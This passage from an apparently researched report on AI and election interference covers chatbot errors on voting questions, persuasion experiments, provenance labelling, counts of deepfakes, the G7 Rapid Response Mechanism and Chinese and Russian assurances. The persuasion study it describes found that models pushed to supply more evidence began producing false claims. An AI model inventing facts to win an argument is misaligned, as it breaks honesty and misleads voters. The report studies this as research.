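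In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Most of these had the basic facts right but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline. Errors in 12% of answers could have misled people badly enough to affect their ability to vote. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, compared with 61% for Meta's. The average across all six models was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. The models did much better with conspiracy theories. None affirmed the false claims in the English questions more than 4% of the time, which agrees with the Brennan Center's finding.

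These figures probably overstate the nationwide error rate, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits. They also reached five of the six models through developer connections, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* also cites errors outside the United States, in research before Scotland's May 2026 election in which chatbots got 34% of questions wrong.

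Two studies published in December 2025 measured how well chatbots persuade voters when instructed to, as opposed to giving wrong polling dates, which is usually accidental. David Rand of Cornell University worked on both, and 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* summarises them. In the first, published in *Nature*, 2,306 Americans talked in August and September 2024 with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him.

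The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the researchers recruited 1,530 and 2,118 people before the 2025 national elections. Many of the shifts there reached 10 points. Rand thought American voters moved less because they already knew so much about the candidates.

The second study, in *Science*, examined why chatbots are persuasive. The researchers had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Packing an argument with as many factual claims as possible worked best, but models pushed for more facts eventually ran out of true ones and began producing false ones. Rand thought the falsehoods were a by-product of asking for more and more evidence, and did not think they were more persuasive than truths.

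Both studies measured what people told researchers after a conversation they had agreed to have. A foreign operator would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and some of the change might fade before election day. So a 10-point shift in an experiment does not imply a similar swing in an election. Still, the shift is much larger than researchers usually find for political advertising, and the accord did not cover persuasion by chatbots.

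Operators also use AI to write for human readers, as DC Weekly did. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. According to Ahmed, the operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, and real outlets published some of the work. OpenAI acted although the accord had never required it to police text. Companies can therefore act without having made a promise, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold them to.

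### How a label gets lost

A provenance signal has to survive the whole journey from generator to platform to viewer, and the two main kinds fail in different places.

Signed metadata travels in the same file as the picture. Under the C2PA standard, the generator writes a record of which tool made the image, computes a digital fingerprint of the image, and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. A platform can check the signature and recompute the fingerprint, and the check fails if somebody has altered the picture or the record. This works well as long as the record is there, but a screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms discard metadata when they compress an upload.

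To add an invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID, the generator adjusts an image's pixels in a pattern too faint to see. A matching detector later estimates whether the pattern is present. The watermark can survive compression or a screenshot, although heavy editing may weaken it. Its main drawback is that only someone with the right detector can read it. Norden told Hendrix that a California law in force since August 2026 requires companies to mark their images but does not require marks that other companies' tools can read.

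Even if the mark arrives intact, the platform has to look for it, keep the result and show the viewer a label. If the viewer saves the picture and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has to repeat these steps, possibly with a file that has lost its metadata. The viewer also can't conclude much from a missing label, because the picture may be a real photograph, a fake that lost its mark, or the output of a tool that never adds one.

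The publication Indicator tested this chain in 2025 by putting 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators, which should be the easiest case because the same company controls the generator and the platform. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded one AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in the description, which few people open.

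The 30% figure describes labeling of the testers' own posts, not of all AI content in circulation. It is still one of the most useful figures on the companies' promises, because it measures what the platforms did and anyone can repeat the test. It does not establish a breach, because the accord only committed companies to "working toward" marking content.

Chatbots could help by reading the marks when someone asks about a picture. After California's law took effect, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most don't look for them. Norden described Gemini as the exception. It had begun to check the metadata, which improved its answers, and it presented the metadata as only one piece of evidence. But by October, Google had removed the visible watermark from Gemini's own images and kept only the invisible one, so viewers now depend on a platform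 or a detection tool to identify those images as AI-generated.

### How many fakes did people find?

Before and after the 2024 elections, people expected a great deal of AI deception. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Counts of AI deception in 2024 were much lower than these worries suggested.

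The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of summer 2024. The total leaves out content that spread less widely, private messages, and fakes that researchers could not identify.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, then both at Princeton University, reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world for the Knight Institute in December 2024, using a collection by the magazine *Wired*. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some campaigns had used AI to translate a candidate's speech, for instance, and journalists in Venezuela had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI and usually found that it was low.

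That month, Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social issues had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated during the main elections of 2024. The fact-checkers chose what to examine, so their sample may differ from what users saw. Meta has since ended its American fact-checking programme, so nobody can calculate the same figure for the American midterms of 2026.

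| Who counted | Elections | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Britain, France and EU, 2024 | AI-made items that went viral | 27 |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Worldwide, mostly 2024 | Known election deepfakes in one collection | 78, of which 39 were not meant to deceive |
| Meta | Major elections, 2024 | AI's share of fact-checked misinformation | Under 1% |
| NewsGuard | US midterms, 2026 | Appearances of false claims, AI-made or not | 432 |

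These counts use different units, so they cannot show a trend. For 2026, EconoTimes reports that NewsGuard had found 32 false claims about the midterms in 432 places across 12 platforms by 26 October. X accounted for 57% of these appearances. NewsGuard did not establish how many of the claims involved AI, and its total may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to deepfakes.

Researchers also disagreed about why 2024 had been quiet. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) attributed the quiet to the images' poor quality. If that was right, the quiet was temporary, and Norden said in 2026 that the text inside AI images, which might have given them away a couple of years earlier, had become "super convincing".

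### Why a quiet year does not show that the safeguards worked

The companies' promise in the accord to prevent deceptive AI content may not explain why little of it turned up in 2024. Safeguards against AI can only stop people who would otherwise have used it, and deceivers had simpler methods, such as putting a false caption on an old video or slowing down a recording to make a politician sound drunk. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, found that such "cheapfakes" were about seven times as common as AI fakes in the election misinformation it collected. If attackers didn't need AI, AI fakes would probably have been rare with or without the accord.

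Much of the AI content that did spread was not seriously intended to pass as real. Trump posted a cartoonish AI image of Taylor Swift endorsing him, and Musk and other Trump supporters shared AI memes mocking Harris. Zeve Sanderson, who directs a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, told Michigan Public that such images are meant to make a candidate look noble or an opponent look evil, rather than to change minds. He added that people could have made them with ordinary editing tools. Weeks before the American vote, the Atlantic Council (2024) observed that people had treated most deepfakes "more like memes than credible evidence".

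OpenAI reported that it rejected over 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates on the two main American tickets in the month before the 2024 election (cited in Greene et al., 2025). This is good evidence that the filter was running, but it does not show how many of the users wanted to deceive anyone, and many were probably making jokes. It also does not show how many then used another generator, such as Midjourney or an open model on their own computer.

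The deeper difficulty is that measuring the accord's effect would require similar elections in which the companies had not made their promises. No such elections exist for 2024, because the companies behind the large platforms and generators operate almost everywhere and signed at the same time. Comparing 2024 with earlier years doesn't help much, since good image and voice generators had only recently become widely available. Nor does comparing it with 2026, because although the accord had lapsed by then, the generators had also improved, Meta had dropped its American fact-checkers, and OpenAI had added new restrictions of its own.

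The lack of a comparison also makes it hard to show that the safeguards were useless. The fake video of James Talarico spread widely in October 2026, but nobody knows how many similar videos the safeguards prevented.

Counts also miss whatever investigators fail to find. The Atlantic Council thought it almost certain that some state operations using AI remained undiscovered in 2024, and Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024) reported experts' warnings that the full story was not yet known. After the midterms two years later, Bode and Groome wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that fundamental questions still remained about the technology's reliability and effectiveness.

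Companies could answer part of the question themselves by introducing a new label in some regions a few weeks before others, or showing it to a random half of users, and then measuring how often each group shared marked fakes. This would show whether one of the promised measures changed what people did, though not whether the accord changed an election. The accord did not ask for such experiments. By August 2026 its text had become hard to find, and Norden told Hendrix that, as far as he could tell, the companies' website for the agreement was gone.

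## The G7 statements and the Rapid Response Mechanism

The G7 governments first promised to act together against election interference in 2018, six years before the companies signed the Munich accord. The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, and the leaders meet once a year. The governments' promises have no expiry date, unlike the companies', but they are political commitments that no court can enforce.

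### From Charlevoix to Evian

The G7's foreign and security ministers did the preparatory work in Toronto in April 2018. Their *Defending Democracy* lists examples of threats, including tampering with results, hacking electoral systems, spreading disinformation from hijacked accounts and threatening people who live in G7 countries. The ministers wanted the G7 to "coordinate deterrent actions" and to develop a joint process for attributing cyber operations "where appropriate". This wording is about as loose as the wording the companies later chose.

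The G7 leaders met that June in Charlevoix, Quebec, and issued the *Charlevoix Commitment on Defending Democracy from Foreign Threats* (2018). They promised to "prevent, thwart and respond to malign interference", which covers both defence and response, and to establish a Rapid Response Mechanism to help them identify threats and coordinate. IT World Canada's *G7 vows to work with ISPs, social media to fight abuse* reported that Donald Trump, after leaving the summit, told his staff not to endorse its main communiqué. The commitment on democracy was a separate document, however, and the United States took part in the Mechanism from the start.

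The G7 made its most specific promise at its summit in Apulia, Italy, in June 2024. Global News' *G7 leaders pledge action against foreign interference* (2024) reports that the leaders ordered a "collective response framework" by the end of that year, which would include publicly exposing "foreign operations of information manipulation". The framework was a promise that states would respond to interference. The leaders also called on technology companies to do more against interference, particularly where it abuses AI. This was a request for more defence, like the one in the 2023 Hiroshima code for AI developers, and no company signed the communiqué.

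Five weeks before the deadline, the G7 foreign ministers called the framework a "crucial step" and condemned the Russian government's use of information manipulation to support its war in Ukraine (Interfax-Ukraine, *Collective response to FIMI is important issue for G7*, 2024).

At Kananaskis, Alberta, in June 2025, the G7 leaders invoked the Charlevoix commitment again but applied it to transnational repression, in which a government uses intimidation or violence to silence critics abroad. Their statement mentions confiscated passports, smear campaigns, spyware and threats against relatives. The leaders promised both defence and response, saying they would support the targets and "increase the costs" for those responsible.

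The 2026 summit in Evian, France, added no commitment on foreign interference. Macron (2026), the host, listed for the press nine statements the leaders had adopted, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, and none was about interference. The geopolitical statement by the G7 (2026) covers Ukraine, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific but does not mention elections, information manipulation or the Mechanism. Macron said several leaders had stressed the need to mark AI content because of AI's effect on democracies. The nearest wording they adopted is in their statement on children's safety online. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) quotes that statement as encouraging "continuous dialogue" with companies while "approaches to content transparency continue to be explored".

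The format may explain a little of this silence, since the French hosts wanted short statements on single subjects instead of one long communiqué. But Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counted four affirmations of democracy and human rights in Evian's 9,161 words. The Kananaskis documents had 20 in 6,140 words, so a shortage of space can't be the main reason. Kirton cites one assessment that the other leaders kept to subjects close to Trump's priorities.

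The G7 members promised only to defend against election interference and respond to it. They did not promise to stay out of other countries' elections, and their promises do not bind Russia, China or Iran, the states they most often accuse of interfering. A Russian operation during an election in a G7 country therefore does not by itself show that anyone broke a promise.

### How the Mechanism works

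The Mechanism is a network of officials with a small central staff. Each G7 government and the EU appoints a "focal point", an official who speaks for its ministries and agencies. Canada permanently chairs the Mechanism and runs the secretariat from its foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada. The unit responsible had eight policy and data analysts, according to RRM Canada's *Countering Disinformation* (2024), and it also watches for interference in Canada's own elections.

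Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Sweden and NATO are associate members, a status called "observer" until 2025. Poland joined them in February 2026. Global Affairs Canada's *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism Announcement on Polish Accession* (2026) cited Poland's experience and its "willingness to stand up to malign actors".

The mechanism mostly shares information. *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM)*, an internal Global Affairs Canada note on the first year, records that the focal points had met twice and agreed on terms of reference and rules for exchanging information. The note became public through a Canadian inquiry. The Canadian unit had written six reports on Ukraine's elections and one on the European Parliament's. It had also noticed that domestic groups in the EU were using the same tactics as foreign ones, which made foreign interference harder to identify.

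Working groups take on particular tasks for a limited time. The G7 RRM's *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism Annual Report 2025* lists five:

- Analytics, led by Canada and NATO, trains analysts and runs joint monitoring.
- Collective Response, led by the EU's diplomatic service, identifies ways to respond to incidents.
- Capacity Building, led by Britain, coordinated members' help to Moldova.
- Transnational Repression, led by Canada and the United States, worked on the Kananaskis promises.
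- Subnational Interference, led by Germany, deals with foreign pressure on regions and cities.

The year before, there had also been a group on AI. The G7 RRM's *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism Annual Report 2024* describes how this group, led by NATO, surveyed what members could already do. In December 2024 the group helped run an exercise in Ottawa with people from industry, where officials discussed how serious an AI-enabled operation would have to be before they responded together. The group is missing from the 2025 list. It may have finished its work, but the 2025 report doesn't give any results from it or explain its absence. The United States, which was cutting its own work on foreign influence, went from leading or co-leading three groups to co-leading one.

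The Mechanism's public account of AI in foreign operations also relies heavily on companies. The 2024 report cites OpenAI and other published sources on the use of AI models by Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators, and refers to "secondary reporting" for Taiwan. The governments may know much more from intelligence, but they added little to what the companies had already published.

### How a joint statement comes about

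The Mechanism has not published a procedure for its joint statements, but their wording shows the usual order of events. Some members first make an accusation in their own names. The relevant working group then helps prepare a common text, which the members issue as a joint statement that "notes" the earlier accusations.

The *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM) statement on Russian Influence Campaign*, of 17 January 2025, follows this pattern. It "notes" American, British and Canadian statements about covert work by RT, the broadcaster in the Tenet Media case, and by the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm. It adds no evidence of its own, but it goes slightly further by saying that these statements "reveal" that the Kremlin funded and directed the work, which implies that the other members accepted the accusation.

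The members were more guarded about Iran in September 2025. The *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM) Statement on Iranian Transnational Repression* attributes its allegations of attempted killings and kidnappings to earlier statements, using the phrase "According to those statements". All the G7 members issued it, but only two associates, Australia and New Zealand, joined them. The Netherlands is not among the issuers, although it had condemned Iran in its own statement. The text mentions no earlier statements by three of the issuers, Italy, Japan and the EU.

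A joint statement therefore mostly lets more governments support an accusation. This can help, because a state that Britain alone accuses can dismiss the charge as part of a bilateral quarrel, which is harder to do when eight parties sign. But the process is slow. American prosecutors set out their case against RT's covert work in September 2024, four months before the joint statement.

A national government can expose an operation much faster. Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada* lists official updates from 7 and 21 April 2025 on an information operation on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and on a repression operation. Canada voted on 28 April, so voters could read about both before election day.

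### What the G7 delivered

| Promise | What followed | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the Mechanism (Charlevoix, 2018) | In operation within about a year | Yes |
| Coordinate deterrent actions (Toronto, 2018) | First joint statement in January 2025; no known joint sanction | Only what members publish |
| Report every year (foreign ministers, 2021) | Reports since 2022 | Yes |
| Write a response framework by the end of 2024 (Apulia) | Finished on time, by the Mechanism's own account | No |
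| Expose information manipulation (Apulia) | One joint statement on an influence campaign; a report on Moldova | Yes |
| Raise the cost of repression abroad (Kananaskis, 2025) | Two joint statements | Statements yes, costs no |

The G7 has a better record of setting up bodies and writing documents than of exposing foreign interference. The Mechanism's 2025 annual report lists three joint statements that year, but only the January statement concerned an influence campaign. The other two were about repression by Hong Kong's police and by Iran. A list of statements published with Global Affairs Canada's *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism* also includes an August 2025 item about a Chinese-linked information operation against G7 members and others, but the item links to an outside website and the annual report does not include it. The secretariat released findings from its joint monitoring of Moldova's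 election in April 2026, more than six months after the vote (Global Affairs Canada, *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM) releases report on joint monitoring*, 2026).

The 2024 and 2025 reports also seem to count the same January statement, so anyone adding up the two would count it twice. The 2024 report presents a "first-of-its-kind" collective statement on RT and the Social Design Agency as an achievement of 2024. The only such statement in the published lists is dated 17 January 2025, and the 2025 report includes it too. The members may have agreed the text in December and published it later.

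The framework is harder to assess because the G7 does not appear to have published it. Canada's list of the Mechanism's publications includes the annual reports and joint statements but not the framework. According to the 2024 report, the framework covers principles, the roles of participants, the tools available to them, and ways to evaluate a response. The report does not specify what sort of operation would trigger a response, or whether any member must join in. Keeping such thresholds secret is defensible, since an operator who knew them could stay just below them. But the secrecy means that the claim that the framework arrived "on time" is self-reported, and outsiders can't tell whether the members have ever failed to follow it. The G7 published a compendium of tools as part of its later framework on transnational repression, so the members could probably publish something similar on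 information manipulation.

No sanction is known to have resulted from a joint statement. A list of related measures attached to the January statement includes American, British, Canadian and EU sanctions, but these were already in place. The EU had used a new sanctions framework in December 2024 against 16 people and three entities involved in Russia's destabilising actions abroad. The 2025 report covers all three of that year's statements and mentions no sanction that followed from them. Each government, or the EU, decides on sanctions under its own laws, and the Mechanism can at most help them coordinate. Some members did respond with sanctions, but there is little evidence that the Mechanism led them to do so.

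### Describing an operation before knowing who runs it

The Mechanism has also adopted a common position on the Information Manipulation Set, a method for describing an operation whose author is still unknown. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, developed the method and agreed it with the EU's diplomatic service, according to EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels organisation that studies disinformation.

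A set is a group of behaviours, tools and tactics that analysts attribute to one actor or group of actors, even if they can't yet name it. Suppose French analysts find forty fake news sites built from the same template, and German analysts find accounts that always share links to those sites within minutes. They can record both under one label, along with the servers and writing habits involved. When a similar site appears in Italy, analysts there can check whether it belongs to the same set. If someone later links one of the servers to a company, that helps explain everything in the set.

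The Italian Foreign Ministry's *The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism supports a new common framework* describes tactical, operational and strategic levels of analysis. The aim is to move from examining individual pieces of manipulative content to understanding how the hostile actor behaves.

The method addresses a weakness in the promises. If governments wait for proof of who is responsible for an operation, the election may be over before they act. With a shared description, they can warn voters or ask platforms to look at a network while the investigation continues. The description could also help prevent two countries from counting the same operation twice or giving it different names.

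But the method helps more with defence than with response. A government can't sanction or prosecute an unnamed set, and exposing one puts little pressure on the state behind it. Grouping also involves judgement, and analysts who define a set too loosely may combine unrelated campaigns. There is little evidence yet on whether the common position makes joint responses faster.

### From elections to exiles

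Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025 and made transnational repression a priority. That year the Mechanism's three objectives were to respond jointly to foreign threats, counter repression, and improve its own administration. Over 30 analysts spent a week in October learning to detect digital repression, and in November officials tested the new framework on repression in an exercise in Ottawa. Canada and Britain also launched a fund for non-profit groups that protect journalists, dissidents and others from digital attacks. Four governments and two private organisations contributed C$34 million to it.

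The G7 RRM says it addresses repression because it is an important means of foreign interference. In its statement on Hong Kong's arrest warrants, it also argued that such acts undermine national security, sovereignty, human rights and the safety of communities. The idea predates 2025, as the Toronto ministers included threats against individuals in their 2018 examples, and the Mechanism discussed repression in its reports for 2022 and 2023. Repression can also affect elections directly, because a candidate or voter with relatives in Hong Kong or Iran may be afraid to speak. Canada's April 2025 update on a repression operation was part of its work to protect the general election.

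Another possible reason, which the G7 does not give, is that attribution is often much easier. Hong Kong's police openly announced the warrants and bounties that the August statement criticised, so nobody had to prove who was responsible. The United States also supported the two repression statements while it was withdrawing from other joint work on influence operations. A group that needs its members' agreement will tend to act where the facts are public and political support is easier to get.

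The Mechanism was still useful for elections after the shift. The analysts who trained in October also learned to use AI detection tools and preserve evidence, which helps against influence operations too, and the Moldovan monitoring took place in the same year. But the Apulia promise was about information manipulation, and since January 2025 the members have issued no further joint statement accusing a state of running an influence campaign.

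### Who checks

The Mechanism writes its own annual reports, which include sections by governments about themselves. Germany's section on its February 2025 election shows the difficulty with this self-reporting. It says Russia carried out several covert influence operations, partly to affect how people voted, and that they had little reach. Yet it concludes that there was "no interference in the election process". This makes sense only if interference means something narrow, such as tampering with the vote itself. The Toronto ministers had used a much wider meaning in 2018. The 2024 report also wrongly calls Moldova's election that year parliamentary; the 2025 report correctly calls it presidential.

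The main outside check comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, a network of academics, students and professionals that has published compliance reports since 1996. Volunteers do the work, and the group takes no direct funding for it. They choose about 20 commitments from each summit and look for public evidence of what each member did in the following year. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The group averages these scores and converts the averages to percentages, so −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

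The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) assessed 20 of the summit's 469 commitments, but none on the response framework or election interference. The closest was a commitment to counter malicious cyber activity, on which every member scored +1. The summit's overall average of 92% therefore does not measure whether the G7 kept its promise on the framework.

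In the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) scored compliance with two commitments on repression. The first was to foster a common understanding of repression, raise awareness and promote accountability. Canada, Britain, the United States and the EU scored +1, Japan 0, and France, Germany and Italy −1, for an average of about +0.13, or 56%. The second commitment, to support the targets of repression and the civil society groups that work against it, scored 75%. The average for all 20 commitments was 80%.

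The three scores of −1 are hard to reconcile with the record. Within the assessment period, France, Germany and Italy all joined the September 2025 statement on Iran, which was an attempt to raise awareness of repression and hold Iran to account. The analysts may have required action on all three parts of the commitment, or national measures beyond a joint text. Either standard would be defensible, but a score can depend heavily on which one the analysts use. With eight members, changing those three scores from −1 to 0 would raise the result from 56% to 75%.

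A compliance score can show whether outsiders found public evidence that a government acted on its promise. It can't cover secret action, which is an important gap for a mechanism built on sharing intelligence. It also isn't meant to measure whether the action worked, and the averages weight easy and hard commitments equally. The members scored 100% on biodiversity but 31% on a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, where they had promised to produce something definite. High averages may therefore partly reflect how little many of the promises required.

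Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's assessment of Evian also produces percentages, but it compares the summit's text with goals that analysts had written beforehand and thought the leaders should adopt. All seven goals on foreign interference got an F, the worst result of 15 subjects. The same analyst wrote and graded those seven goals. The grades confirm that the leaders adopted nothing on the subject, but they don't show that any government broke an earlier promise.

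The scores are more useful for showing what happens when governments change. The United States scored 95% on the Apulia commitments in December 2024, under Joe Biden, who had agreed to them. By May 2025, four months into Trump's second term, its score had fallen to 75%, while every other member's had risen or stayed the same.

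## Assurances from states accused of interfering

Russia, China and Iran have rarely promised not to interfere in other countries' elections. Xi Jinping reportedly made such a promise in private in 2023. Russia has offered one several times, on condition that the United States promise the same.

### Xi's assurance to Biden

Xi met Joe Biden in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) called their discussion "candid and constructive", but the public did not learn of a promise on elections until 30 January 2024, when CNN (2024) broadcast an exclusive report. The written version, which KSL republished as *Xi Jinping promised Biden that China wouldn't interfere in 2024 election*, relied on two unnamed people familiar with the conversations. One of them said that Biden had raised the subject and that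 the exchange was brief. Shortly before the broadcast, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated the assurance to Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Bangkok.

Neither government published Xi's words, so the public has only CNN's paraphrases, which differ. CNN wrote that Xi had promised China would not interfere in the 2024 presidential election, but said on air that he had promised China would not meddle in "the 2024 election", which also included races for the whole House of Representatives and a third of the Senate. The White House declined to comment. China's foreign ministry told CNN that China "does not interfere in U.S. elections". That statement covers every race, but it describes a policy and does not confirm that Xi promised Biden anything.

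The reports also don't say what Xi meant by interference or whose conduct his promise covered. If he meant it as American intelligence agencies do, he promised only that China would leave registration, voting and counting alone. Some American officials doubted that he could see everything his security agencies did. Biden had said in 2023 that Xi was embarrassed about the Chinese balloon shot down over the United States because he hadn't known what it was. A leader could therefore make such a promise sincerely, and his own officials could still break it. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress he would believe the promise when he saw it kept.

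### What American intelligence found about China

Biden and Xi exchanged warnings about the election by telephone on 2 April 2024 (Miller, Tang and Hussein, 2024, *Biden, Xi exchange warnings on 2024 election and Taiwan*). Later that month, after three days of meetings in China, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States had seen Chinese attempts to "influence and arguably interfere" in the coming elections (McCarthy, 2024, *Blinken tells CNN the US has seen evidence of China attempting to*).

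The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, was more specific in a series of public updates. In July, ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024) said that China probably did not plan to influence the presidential result, but that it might target candidates lower on the ballot, as it had in a handful of races in 2022. By early September the agencies had concluded that it was doing so. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) said China was still "not seeking to influence the Presidential election", but was trying to influence congressional races to oppose candidates of either party whom it saw as threatening its core interests, especially over Taiwan.

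The official who briefed reporters on these findings did not say how many races were affected, according to Fortune (2024). A *Washington Post* analysis carried by the Sun Journal put the number in the "tens". Sixteen days later, Microsoft's *Russia, Iran, and China continue influence campaigns in final weeks* (2024) named four Republican critics of China attacked by the network also known as Spamouflage. Microsoft links the network, which had spread the fake Terry Gou endorsement in Taiwan, to China's Ministry of Public Security.

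The clearest case was in Tennessee, where the accounts began criticising Senator Marsha Blackburn in late September and were promoting her Democratic opponent, Gloria Johnson, by early October. The posts about Blackburn got almost no response from real people. Other accounts accused Representative Michael McCaul of Texas of insider trading and attacked Representative Barry Moore of Alabama, often in antisemitic language. About two dozen accounts accused Senator Marco Rubio of corruption, although he was not up for election that year.

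The verdict on Xi's assurance depends on which promise he made:

| If Xi promised that China would not... | What investigators reported | Did China keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper with registration, voting or counting | No foreign actor trying to do this by early September 2024 | Apparently |
| Try to influence who became president | China not trying to do this, as of October | Probably |
| Covertly influence any race in 2024 | Covert campaigns against congressional candidates | No |

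The middle verdict is only "probably" because some accounts in the same Chinese network posed as Trump supporters and claimed that the election would be stolen. DFRLab's *Trends in China’s US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024), a review by the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, describes these accounts. One of their posts, which repeated a false RT story about the Biden administration, reached hundreds of thousands of people after the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones shared it. DFRLab did not think China preferred either candidate and saw the aim as wearing down trust in democracy, but posing as Americans to tell voters that a presidential election is rigged is still election interference.

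Even if China did stay out of the presidential contest, the promise may not be the reason. According to the agencies' assessment of the 2020 election, China considered trying to influence the presidential result and decided against it, three years before Xi's promise. DFRLab notes that Beijing thought the consequences of exposure too serious. A minority of analysts thought China had taken some steps against Trump. If the majority was right, a promise limited to the presidency was shallow, because it required China only to continue what it was already doing. A promise that also covered Congress would have required China to change its behavior, and the Chinese campaigns in congressional races went ahead.

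The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024*, a memo declassified in October 2024, fits this reading. It judged that China wanted to denigrate American democracy without seeming to interfere in the presidential race, but might be "more willing to meddle" in some congressional races.

China denied all the accusations. When Microsoft published its findings, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China "has no intention and will not interfere in the US election", according to Deccan Herald's *Chinese influence operation targets US down-ballot races, Microsoft says* (2024). The day after the vote, the embassy referred only to "the US presidential election", as TASS's *China expects US to develop bilateral relations under next president* reported. The difference probably means little, since officials often use the two phrases loosely. But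 when a promise has no agreed text, a government can later choose the wording that suits it.

An accuser can also stretch the meaning of "interference". In July 2026 the White House (2026) said that China and its proxies had bought, stolen or hacked the voter registration data of up to 220 million Americans, and pointed out that the agencies' definition of interference includes targeting such data. Bower, Curlee and colleagues (2026) replied in *Everything Trump’s Election Speech Did Not Prove* that much of this data is for sale, and that the released documents describe China using it to analyse public opinion, not to alter anyone's registration. Ruffino (2026) reported in *China rejects Trump's election interference accusations as 'groundless'* that China said it had "never" interfered in American elections. Trump's accusation was about the 2020 election, so it doesn't show whether China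 kept a promise made in 2023.

### Russia's offers of a mutual pledge

On 25 September 2020, less than six weeks before an American election, Vladimir Putin proposed a four-point agreement with the United States (China Daily, 2020). The two governments would resume regular high-level talks on information security and keep emergency channels open between their nuclear and computer-incident centres. They would also sign an agreement on preventing incidents in "the information space", modelled on the 1972 Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea. Finally, they would exchange guarantees not to intervene in each other's internal affairs, including elections, by digital means.

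BuzzFeed News reported in December 2017 that Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, had already brought a proposal for a non-interference agreement to Washington that July. American officials turned it down, partly because Russia would have expected the United States to stop supporting democratic groups in Russia. Russia regards that support as interference, while the United States regards it as legitimate and mostly open, so the two governments would have been promising to stop different things.

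Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, later suggested copying the letters in which the Soviet Union, when the United States recognised it in 1933, promised not to support propaganda against the American political system. That precedent is less encouraging than he implied. In 1935 American communists took part in a congress of the Communist International in Moscow. The United States protested that this broke the promise, and the Soviet government answered that it had accepted no obligations on behalf of the International. A government today can likewise say that its promise does not cover a marketing firm or a "patriotic" hacker.

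The Trump administration did not accept Putin's offer. In October 2020 John Demers, head of the Justice Department's national security division, announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over cyberattacks, including a hack-and-leak operation before the 2017 French election. He said the case showed why Putin's proposal was "nothing more than dishonest rhetoric and cynical and cheap propaganda". In a fact-check, VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, called Putin's statement misleading because Russia had intervened in several countries and denied all of it.

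That denial was a serious problem for any deal. A government that says it has never interfered can promise not to interfere without committing to any change. The comparison with the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea does not help much either, because influence operations are designed to hide who is responsible. The 1972 agreement dealt with warships and aircraft that came dangerously close to each other, which both crews could see, and the two navies met every year to go through the complaints.

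In 2019 the American analyst Samuel Charap and the Russian analyst Ivan Timofeev made a reasonable case in *War on the Rocks* that their governments should still try to agree on limits to political interference. A pledge that listed forbidden acts would at least have given the United States specific grounds for complaint. Putin's public offer included no such list and no way to check compliance.

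### What Russia did in 2024, and how much AI helped

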